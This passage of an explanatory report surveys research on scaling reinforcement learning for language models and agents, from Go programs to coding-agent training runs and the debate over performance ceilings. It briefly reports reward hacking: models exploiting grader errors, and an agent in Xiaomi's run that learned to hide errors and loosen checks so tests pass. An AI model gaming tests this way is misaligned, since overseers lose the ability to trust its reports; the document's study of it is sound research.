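After five months on seven GPUs, QZero reached the rank of 5-dan on an online platform whose top rank is 9-dan. Liu and Wang estimate its Elo at 2,000–2,100 when it plays without search, compared with about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's. But QZero also had far less hardware (AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games), so the experiment doesn't show which method makes better use of compute.

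Liu and Wang also report that QZero improved almost linearly, with no sign of saturation. Their measure adds up the latest network's win rates against saved earlier versions, and the number of these versions grows during training. If they saved networks at regular intervals, the total would rise linearly even if Elo grew only with the logarithm of training time. The result is therefore good evidence that QZero was still improving when the researchers stopped training it, but weak evidence that the rate was constant.

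### Why tree search has not carried over to language models

In 2026 Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with about $10,000 of donated compute, roughly $3,000 of it for the final run. Jang kept the cost down partly by training against KataGo's finished models, which DeepMind's researchers could not do in 2017. Jang was still testing whether the program could also learn from scratch.

Jang recalls on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google researchers tried applying tree structures to language models' reasoning in 2023 or 2024. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can work as well as search did in Go, and Jang offers several reasons why.

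One difference between Go and language-model reasoning is the number of possible moves. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, so 1,600 simulations can return to the promising ones many times. The search formula depends on this because it compares how often the search has tried each move. A language model can continue a line of reasoning in so many ways that it will almost never produce the same step twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1 and the formula would have little to compare.

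Judging unfinished work is also harder for these agents than for Go programs. In Go, the network learns from exact final scores to evaluate positions in the middle of a game, so the search can stop there without playing to the end. An agent halfway through a software repair has no equally reliable measure of its progress. It may have edited the right file for the wrong reason, and the tests might not reveal this until much later.

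Jang also worries that the formula may be too greedy for reasoning. It could favour steps that are obviously correct but bring the model no closer to a solution, such as true statements about a triangle that don't help prove the theorem.

Jang thinks lookahead search may still return in another form, and that it would suit mathematics better than business negotiation because a mathematician can more easily tell which paths have failed and go back. Language models already abandon one approach and try another within a single attempt, without an explicit search tree. But for now their training resembles Jang's example of the 100 games, because every token in a successful rollout gets equal credit.

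### Generated tasks in place of a board game

DeepMind also tried to give agents a steady supply of suitable challenges across many games, as self-play does within a single game. Its 2021 paper *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* describes XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Each task combined a landscape, a game and sometimes other players. Goals ranged from "be near the purple cube" to versions of hide and seek, and the simulator could check them all automatically.

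The developers wanted every task to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent, so the training program changed the mix of tasks as the agent improved. It also adjusted the task generator's settings, favouring those that produced more capable agents. At the end of each generation, new agents learned from the best of the old ones and then trained further among stronger players.

By the fifth and last generation, each agent had practised on 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. DeepMind tested the agents on games and landscapes kept out of training. They earned some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person. With 30 minutes of further training, they could also adapt to some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn.

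This shows that a generator can take over part of an opponent's role by keeping tasks at a useful level of difficulty. It is weaker evidence that improvement can continue indefinitely, because five generations is a short record and DeepMind judged each agent relative to what its current set of trained players could achieve. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the technical paper, presents this shifting standard as part of the method, in which each generation raises the scores and also redefines how the next is scored. DeepMind itself described the process as limited by the range of tasks that XLand could express and by the agent's network.

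### What sandboxed tasks share with games

Coding, office and web tasks in sandboxes have several of the properties that made self-play work:

- An agent can attempt a task thousands of times from the same starting point.
- For many tasks, software can score each attempt without a human judge.
- Developers can select tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, much as XLand's training program did.

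They lack others, or have them only in part:

- **An opponent that improves with the agent.** Someone has to supply harder tasks as the agent improves, unless models can learn to set tasks for themselves.
- **An exact score.** A test suite can reject a correct repair or pass an agent that downloaded the answer, while Tromp–Taylor scoring settles every finished game of Go.
- **A simulator identical to the real thing.** An imitation of Airbnb leaves out much of what happens on the actual site, including the behaviour of its customers.
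- **Fast lookahead.** AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A coding agent may need hundreds of tool calls and a full test run to find out whether one approach works.
- **A single skill to master.** Every game of Go is practice for the next one, but an agent that gets better at repairing Python libraries may not get better at filling in spreadsheets.

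## Ceilings when the set of tasks is fixed

The second premise of the argument for continued gains is that RL on sandboxed tasks also raises scores steadily as compute grows. In the best-controlled evidence, which comes from training on a fixed set of mathematics problems, scores rose smoothly and predictably but approached a ceiling.

### A forecast tested over 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They held 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate.

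The longest run used about a quarter of the study's 400,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores from the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. A forecast for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also held when its training was extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its possible gain halfway through the run and 98% by the end. The second half therefore mostly tested whether a nearly flat curve would stay flat, which is easier to forecast than a steep rise. On the same curve, a further tenfold increase in compute, to a million GPU-hours, would add less than 0.015 to the pass rate.

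The researchers increased compute by repeating the same problems. The longest run had 7,400 steps of 2,048 attempts each. With 16 attempts per problem, each step covered 128 problems, so the run made about 18 passes through the whole set. The model repeated the hard problems more often than that because the training program permanently dropped any problem once its pass rate reached 90%.

The study also covers reasoning more than agents, because the model wrote its answers without using tools. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding problems together, and both scores followed their forecasts, but they leave many-step agent tasks to future work. Extending the result calls for caution, because Cheng and colleagues found forecasts less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier, than in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues, who studied video games, also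 argue that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment.

### What moved the ceiling

Three repeats of the same training recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Several changes had larger effects:

| Setup | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe: 8 billion parameters, 768 attempts per step, answers up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 |
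| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout, the larger model | 0.710 |

Scout also overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Numerical precision had a large effect on the ceiling in the early experiments. One program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors distort training. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

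The loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes to the weights, also affected the ceiling. With the one in ByteDance's DAPO, the model stops learning from a token in a successful attempt once the token's probability has risen past a limit. An alternative called CISPO limits the token's influence but lets the model keep learning from it, and training with CISPO reached a much higher ceiling.

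These gains are not additive. The researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Going back to the old loss function or the lower precision hardly changed the smaller model's ceiling, because the rest of the recipe compensated, though the higher precision still helped Scout.

Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. They included how to average the loss over tokens, how to normalise advantages and whether to penalise long answers. However, a run that improves faster can end up with a worse result. With 768 attempts per step, the model made half its possible gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, it took about 10,900 but ended up higher, so a developer who compared the two after a short run would have chosen the worse one.

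### Running out of useful problems

Performance may level off partly because fewer and fewer groups of attempts have mixed results, and the model learns only from those groups. The average pass rate alone does not show how many groups are mixed. A model that solves every problem 65% of the time gets mixed results in almost every group of 16 attempts. A model that always solves 65% of its problems and never solves the others has the same average but gets no mixed groups, so it stops learning. Real runs lie between these extremes, but training pushes them towards the second.

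A model might also memorise the problems it sees most often. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the total amount of training fixed while using fewer problems more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly lower scores on new problems. Repeating each one 100 times caused clear overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems at the expense of others. Khatri and colleagues made only 18 passes, so repetition alone probably didn't set their ceiling, although their recipe was different and some problems came up more often than average.

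### Errors in the grader

Grading errors could also limit how much a model improves. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the scores while training an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. With up to 20% noise, the model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on clean scores, and with 30% noise, within about two. The confidence intervals are wide, so the researchers caution that the true losses could be larger.

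*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains when grading errors stop training from improving a model. It depends on the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.6, so correct answers still score higher on average. If the difference is zero, the score carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks, the effect of training also switched from improvement to decline at zero.

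A grader's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them. The training curve might then show no ceiling even though the model had stopped improving at the real task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the conditions under which reward keeps rising while correctness falls. They also prove that the data from training are not, in general, enough to detect this problem, and propose having someone audit a sample of the answers.

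### When attempts become too alike

RL works by comparing different attempts, but it also tends to make them more alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes a feedback loop in which training makes successful choices more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed. Further training then reinforces an even narrower set of choices. Researchers call the end of this process entropy collapse.

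Entropy measures the variety of a model's choices as −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option. Suppose a model can begin a problem in two ways:

| Probabilities of the two approaches | Entropy | Chance that 16 attempts include the rarer one |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | over 99.9% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.33 | 81% |
| 99%, 1% | 0.06 | 15% |

If only the rarer approach works on a harder problem, a model in the last row will usually fail all 16 attempts and learn nothing from them.

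Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why entropy falls even with the group-relative advantage, where the positive and negative advantages in each group cancel out. Training on a success usually lowers entropy and training on a failure usually raises it, and both effects are stronger when the model was already confident in what it wrote. Models tend to be more confident in their correct answers, so the successes have the larger effect.

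In April 2026 Li and colleagues introduced Entrocraft, a way to control this. When entropy falls below a target range, the training program ignores successful attempts and learns only from failures. When entropy is too high, it does the opposite. Lowering the target steadily during training, from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, gave the best results. A constant target made training unstable after about 200,000 samples, because by then the model produced too few failures to learn from.

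They compared Entrocraft with ordinary RL on a 4-billion-parameter model. The scores below are average percentage pass rates on the 2025 AIME (an American mathematics competition) and MATH-500 (an easier test).

| Training samples | AIME, ordinary RL | AIME, Entrocraft | MATH-500, ordinary RL | MATH-500, Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| 200,000 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 75.4 | 78.9 |
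| 300,000 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 |
| 400,000 | 9.4 | 16.2 | 76.6 | 79.9 |

The samples came from a collection of 440,000 questions, so a shortage of new problems is unlikely to explain why ordinary RL stalled. Entrocraft at least postponed the plateau but may not have removed it. On MATH-500, the first doubling of training samples added 2.0 points and the second added only 1.0. The second doubling added more than the first on the AIME, but that test has just 30 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

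Low entropy can be a good sign. A model that has found a good method should become more consistent, and *Long-MDR* diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward stays flat. Entropy also doesn't explain every ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, it fell almost identically with 768 and 2,048 attempts per step, yet the larger batches produced a better model throughout.

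### Does RL create abilities or only make them reliable?

The ceiling may also depend on what the model could do before RL began. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that such methods cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. Researchers disagree about what happens when correct answers are rare.

Researchers usually study these ceilings with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

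Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models solved more mathematics, coding and visual problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but that the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily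 fell. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that their RL versions could.

A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers read some of the solutions. Of 25 hard problems that the starting model occasionally answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. To test whether lost variety explained the result, the researchers made the RL model's choices more random until its entropy matched the starting model's. The RL model improved a little but still fell behind.

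Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it already had but does not give it new ones. Even if they are right, RL can still improve a model a great deal. For all six RL algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so the algorithms had captured only part of what the starting model could already do.

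The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, who argued that most RL runs were too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They kept training stable with measures such as controlling entropy and periodically resetting the reference model, which limits how far training can drift. They reported that the trained model found solutions that the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling.

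### How later experiments changed the dispute

Much of the 2026 evidence from mathematics and science supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, answering correctly once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, minus the problems that the starting model solved but the RL model got wrong in all eight attempts, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and 3.5% of those results held up.

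A token limit can make this difference look larger than it is. On one group of problems where RL had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.44 and the RL models 0.68. When Yang let the starting models use 64,000 tokens, they scored 0.80. When the later ProRL model was tested on physics at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. However, eight attempts are too few to rule out rare new abilities, and all 20 models were trained from models that had already learned to reason at length.

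*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. The test used 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each one within 64 attempts. But another experiment in the paper supports ProRL's point about short runs. Restarting training from an apparent plateau and running 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408.

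More reliable behaviour involves more than choosing whatever the starting model already gave the highest probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL. The original model wrote most of each answer, but a program used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time.

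| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model with 4% of tokens from the RL model | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

A few choices therefore accounted for most of the gain, and a single opening word for about a third of it. Sharpening the original model's preferences gave no consistent improvement on these problems. The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, so the gain in accuracy did not require losing as much variety as the RL model did.

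Results may differ for agents, because they can gather information during an attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL model solved 81. On questions with two independent searches, the original model solved 82 and the RL model solved 86. On mathematics, which was not in the training data, both models solved 84.

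These differences are small. Across the two kinds of search question, the RL model gained ten problems and lost two, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. By contrast, training the model to imitate worked examples of the same 200 questions reduced the number of sequential questions it could solve to 73. Zhai and colleagues also found that the RL agent improved mostly in how it used the information it retrieved, rather than in what it searched for.

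That finding suggests one way greater reliability can become a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds independently, and one mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete the task in 37% of attempts. By the pass@256 test it has gained a new ability, although it has not learned any new kind of step. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the actual numbers would differ, but the distinction between reliability and ability matters less as tasks get longer.

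Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Qu argues that the effect of RL depends on the state of the starting model:

- If it sometimes solves the whole task, RL makes success more frequent.
- If it can do every step but almost never combines them, RL can teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If it lacks one of the steps, it needs other training first.

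In an earlier experiment that Qu describes, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, f and g, but not how to apply one to the result of the other. RL then taught the models to compute f(g(x)). Qu's own experiments with three small models show why RL can fail to teach such combinations. Some models could carry out every basic operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of training on worked examples of combining the operations, RL produced substantial gains.

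Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same idea on mathematics problems. They identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, chose 20 near the limit of its ability, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions. They then applied ordinary RL, and went through the whole process three times. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary RL alone. This shows that a small amount of outside help can give RL more to learn from. It is not evidence that RL alone can extend a model's abilities, because some of the new ability came from the stronger model.

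The dispute is therefore narrower than it was in 2025. On mathematics problems, ordinary RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. It can also combine existing skills in new ways when some attempts succeed, and early evidence suggests that it does so for agents. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was absent from the starting model or merely rare, so pass@k cannot settle the rest of the dispute.

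### What a ceiling implies for renewed tasks

The ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model trained with one recipe on one collection of problems. Scout did better on the same collection, so more could still be learned from those problems. But a developer who keeps the model, the method and the tasks unchanged will eventually gain almost nothing from additional compute. The second premise therefore holds for only part of each run, and continued gains depend on developers changing at least one of the three.

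New tasks will help only if the run levelled off for lack of useful ones. They would not have fixed the rounding errors in Khatri and colleagues' early experiments, and ordinary RL stalled in Li and colleagues' experiment even though plenty of questions were still unused. More problems of the same kind may not help much either, since Tan and colleagues found that repeating problems a moderate number of times worked nearly as well as using new ones. The new tasks need to be harder or different.

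If RL mainly makes existing skills more reliable, developers can still improve agents a lot by training them on longer tasks that combine those skills. Each improvement in reliability would let agents complete longer tasks, and practice on those could improve reliability again. But when a task requires a skill the model lacks, the results of Qu and of Cai and colleagues suggest that developers will need worked examples or better pre-training before RL can help.

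Harder tasks are also harder to grade accurately. Rad and colleagues note that grading noise gets worse in harder domains, especially coding, where tests cover few cases and models increasingly write the tests themselves. Replacing mastered tasks with harder ones could therefore remove one limit on training but make another, grading noise, worse.

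## Training curves of general-purpose agents

Khatri and colleagues could measure a ceiling because they held the model, the method and the problems fixed, whereas companies that train agents at scale keep changing all three. The companies' runs also mix several kinds of task, and a single attempt can involve hundreds of actions. Most of the curves they publish go up, but these curves make it much harder to tell where the gains would stop.

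### Xiaomi's $2.6 million run

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an unusually detailed account of such a run. Xiaomi trained each of its two models on every kind of task at once. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and context following 3%. In a general tool-use task, the agent might work with a folder of documents and several imitation office programs. In a cybersecurity task, it must construct an input that triggers a specific known bug, and the grader checks the type of crash and where in the program it happened.

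Each step of about 25,000 attempts used roughly 3 billion tokens. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the larger model's RL budget, updating its weights took 43.5% and grading took 12.7%.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Spending on RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| DeepSWE score before RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |
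| Share of failures removed | 34% | 33% |

DeepSWE, a public benchmark, tests the kind of work that made up most of the training. The smaller model gained more points than the larger one at about a third of the cost, but it had more room to improve because it failed more tasks at the start. Both models also improved on tests of office automation, visual coding and cybersecurity, though their scores sometimes fell from one saved version to the next.

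Xiaomi's team describes the DeepSWE scores as rising steadily with cumulative cost, but doesn't fit a curve to them or explain why training stopped when it did. A steady rise on an ordinary cost scale has very different implications from a steady rise on a logarithmic one. The team's timeline of interruptions covers 30 steps. Suppose that this was the whole run and that the larger model's score had barely moved by the end of the first step. Doubling the length of the run would then have these effects:

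| Shape of the curve | Score after another $2.6 million |
|---|---|
| Straight line in cost | 86.8 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of cost | 75.5 |
| S-curve that has almost reached its ceiling | about 73 |

The first and last scores fit all three shapes. Only the scores in between can distinguish them, but those fluctuate. Xiaomi has published the run's log, so other researchers can try to work out which shape fits best.

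The smaller model's improvement after RL suggests that it had not reached its limit. After RL, Xiaomi trained both models further using distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of teacher models that specialise in different tasks. The smaller model's final DeepSWE score was 67.9, about two points higher than after RL, while the larger model's was 71.9, slightly lower than after RL.

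Models may be close to the highest score achievable on DeepSWE. In Xiaomi's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0 and Claude Fable 5 70.0. The scores may be this close because the remaining tasks are faulty or extremely hard, or because the models happen to be about equally good. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, the four models in the comparison scored between 25 and 37, which leaves far more room to measure progress.

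### Keeping the attempts under control

The MiMo models' attempts generally grew longer as their scores rose. Some of the extra length is useful, since an agent that checks its work writes more. But one of Xiaomi's experiments shows how longer attempts can also stall a training run.

The team trained two copies of the smaller model on coding tasks alone, with 128 tasks per step. One copy learned only from test results. Its attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and its pass rate became hard to improve. It also learned bad coding practices, such as hiding errors and loosening checks to make tests more likely to pass.

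For the other copy, a grading agent compared all the attempts at each task and ranked the successful ones by quality. The training program then moved some credit from the worse solutions to the better ones. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.75, for a total of 3. If the grader judges two of the successes to be worth half as much as the other two, the program halves the advantages of the worse pair to 0.375, then multiplies all four by 4/3 to restore the total. The better solutions end up with +1.0 and the worse ones with +0.5.

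With this grading, the number of actions per attempt stayed roughly stable, length grew slowly, and the pass rate was still improving at step 52. Both copies started from the same model and had the same kind of tasks, so the first copy's difficulties were not caused by a limit on what the model could learn.

Another problem did not show up in the scores. The MiMo models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. In a comparison run on the larger model, RL gradually changed the router until it sent few tokens to many of these subnetworks. In the layer that the team tracked, the share of subnetworks receiving less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Restoring the router's original settings fixed the imbalance without changing benchmark scores, so the team froze the router for the main runs.

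Even so, both main runs stopped and restarted several times. Xiaomi's failure analysis covers faulty GPU memory, a lost network connection to the grader and a crash in the cluster that ran the security tasks. Other failures came from the training method. After a restart, short attempts finished first, so the scheduling program underestimated how long the rest would be and started more attempts than the memory could hold. Late in the smaller model's run, attempts had grown so long that the data for a single batch exceeded some machines' memory. The interruptions caused delays and added expense, but they are little evidence of whether the models could keep learning. They suggest that longer runs on longer tasks will need better infrastructure as well as more GPUs.

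### A small model on public tasks

Xiaomi also released about 7,000 training tasks and a 9-billion-parameter model to practise on them. The model began as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and first learned to imitate attempts by MiMo. The team then ran RL separately for coding, security, general work and visual design. *MiMo-V2.6* reports scores at each stage, including these:

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
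|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's small coding test | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Xiaomi's small security test | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |

RL raised the small model's score on all 11 tests. The average gain was 10.2 points on Xiaomi's four internal tests, which contain the same kinds of task as the training sets, and 5.9 points on the seven public ones. Without Terminal-Bench, the average gain on the public tests falls to 4.3. The model therefore improved on other kinds of task too, but by less than the internal tests would suggest.

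In several cases, imitation had already contributed more than RL did. On the office workflows, for example, imitation added 25.3 points and RL added 2.8. These results show that RL helps a small agent with only a few thousand tasks. They can't show whether the gains from RL were slowing, because they compare one model before and after training.

### New tasks between runs

Continued gains depend on developers replacing tasks as the agent improves, and *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLang Lab, 2026) comes closer to this situation. The agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Its developers built about 40,000 tasks with automatic graders and trained the agent in several rounds.

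After each round, the developers looked for tasks and types of software that the agent still handled badly. They collected new demonstrations from people and stronger teacher models, then trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the updated collection. This copy attempted each candidate RL task eight times, and the developers kept those it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. RL on those tasks produced the agent for the next round.

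In the last round, the agent's smoothed score on training tasks rose from an early low of about 0.49 to about 0.64. Its score on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.734 before RL to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by the run's planned end at 1,000. The developers chose the version from update 800 for their benchmark tests. Choosing the best of about 50 noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the gain, so the final score is a more reliable measure of what the run achieved.

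The last 200 updates therefore brought no measurable gain on the held-out tasks. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because going from 800 to 1,000 updates increases training by only a quarter. A log-linear curve that gained 0.036 between updates 20 and 800 would gain only about 0.002 over the last 200, far too little to detect.

The agent improved much more across releases than it did in this one RL run. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, *Qwen-CUA* scored 86.2, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3.7, a general model from the same company. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks it completed rose from 2.5% to 18.5%. But new demonstrations, new tasks and a longer memory for screenshots all contributed, and the developers warn against treating the slope across rounds as a controlled measure of scaling. The results support the idea that an agent keeps improving when its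 tasks are renewed, as long as it also gets new help from people and stronger models, but they don't show what RL on new tasks would have achieved alone.

### Long curves made from several runs

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps, far more than Xiaomi's 30. The company trained separate versions of its model for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. The coding and tool-use version's score on SWE-bench Verified rose during training. The science and mathematics version was trained the longest.

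Early in that training, small numerical mismatches like those in Khatri and colleagues' early experiments built up until performance collapsed. Returning to an earlier saved version often didn't help, because the damage had entered the weights many steps before the scores fell. The team found another way to continue:

1. Collect about a million successful attempts from the later part of the run.
2. Train a fresh copy of the model, from before any RL, to imitate them.
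3. Resume RL from that copy.

The team used the same procedure to transfer its progress to newer and better pre-trained models. It also raised the token limit per attempt in stages, from about 8,000 to 128,000. Collapses became rarer as the software improved.

Because the team repaired and upgraded its model along the way, the resulting curve doesn't show how a single model responds to more training. Developers of Go programs likewise kept strength rising partly by switching to larger networks. The curve is encouraging for anyone who expects developers to keep finding improvements, but it is a poor basis for predicting what extra compute alone would achieve.

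At least one published curve mostly levels off. *CodeScout* (2026) describes agents that learn to find the relevant parts of a code repository. The researchers first trained the smallest agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate 4,000 successful searches by their 14-billion-parameter agent, until it reproduced those examples almost perfectly. Even then, RL improved it further, but the reward rose steeply for only about 20 steps before mostly levelling off, and the researchers saw no sign that more training would help.

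Broader training can also make an agent worse at some tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one kind of task after another and found that scores on some benchmarks could fall as the environments became more complex. They recovered the losses by having the model learn from the saved version that had been best in each area. A chart of one rising benchmark would not show such losses, so it matters that Xiaomi reported gains in four areas from a single run.

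### Amodei's log-linear claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the broadest public claim about RL scaling, but without showing a curve. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he noted that other companies had published log-linear curves for mathematics contests, as OpenAI did with o1, and said that Anthropic saw the same pattern across "a wide variety of RL tasks".

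Amodei compared this with the early history of pre-training. GPT-1, a 2018 language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Amodei expects RL to follow the same path as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, companies train a model on a particular office program mainly to help it generalise to other tasks, as they do when they pre-train it on a particular document.

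Anthropic sees far more training runs than any outsider, so the claim deserves some weight, but the company also has a commercial interest in people believing it. Patel said in the same interview that RL has no publicly known scaling law. This was slightly overstated, since Khatri and colleagues had published one for mathematics four months earlier, but none was publicly known for agents.

To check the claim, outsiders would need to know the range of compute, the slope of each line, which tasks Anthropic left out, and whether the scores came from training tasks or from tasks the model had never practised. *Qwen-CUA* shows how much the last point can matter, since its training score rose about four times as much as its held-out score. Meta gives a little more detail about Muse Spark, reporting smooth gains on held-out tasks as well as the log-linear growth on training tasks. The chance of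 at least one success in 16 attempts also grew log-linearly on the training tasks, so RL was not just making the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the dispute about whether RL creates new abilities.

### Which runs companies publish

Companies have more reason to publish their successful runs than their unsuccessful ones. Suppose a company tries ten training recipes on a small budget. Seven flatten or collapse, and three are still improving when the money runs out. The company will probably scale up one of those three and publish its curve. Readers can reasonably conclude from the curve that this recipe works, but not that RL usually keeps improving agents or that the same recipe will keep working at ten times the cost. Microsoft's collapses and Xiaomi's stalled coding run are useful partly because companies rarely describe such failures.

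The decision about when to stop training adds another bias. A company that has spent its budget may stop while the curve is still rising, which makes the run look as if it had no ceiling. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward of an agent answering science questions rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 in 60 steps, with no sign of saturation. At 32 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each, that is about 15,000 attempts, fewer than Xiaomi used in a single step. The agent was also still learning to use its tools, and early gains of this kind can come quickly. Sixty steps were too few to find a ceiling, so the curve doesn't show how far away it is.

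| Run | What increased | Range | Change in score | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6*, larger model | Training steps | 1 to about 30 | 58.4 to 72.6 | Public coding benchmark |
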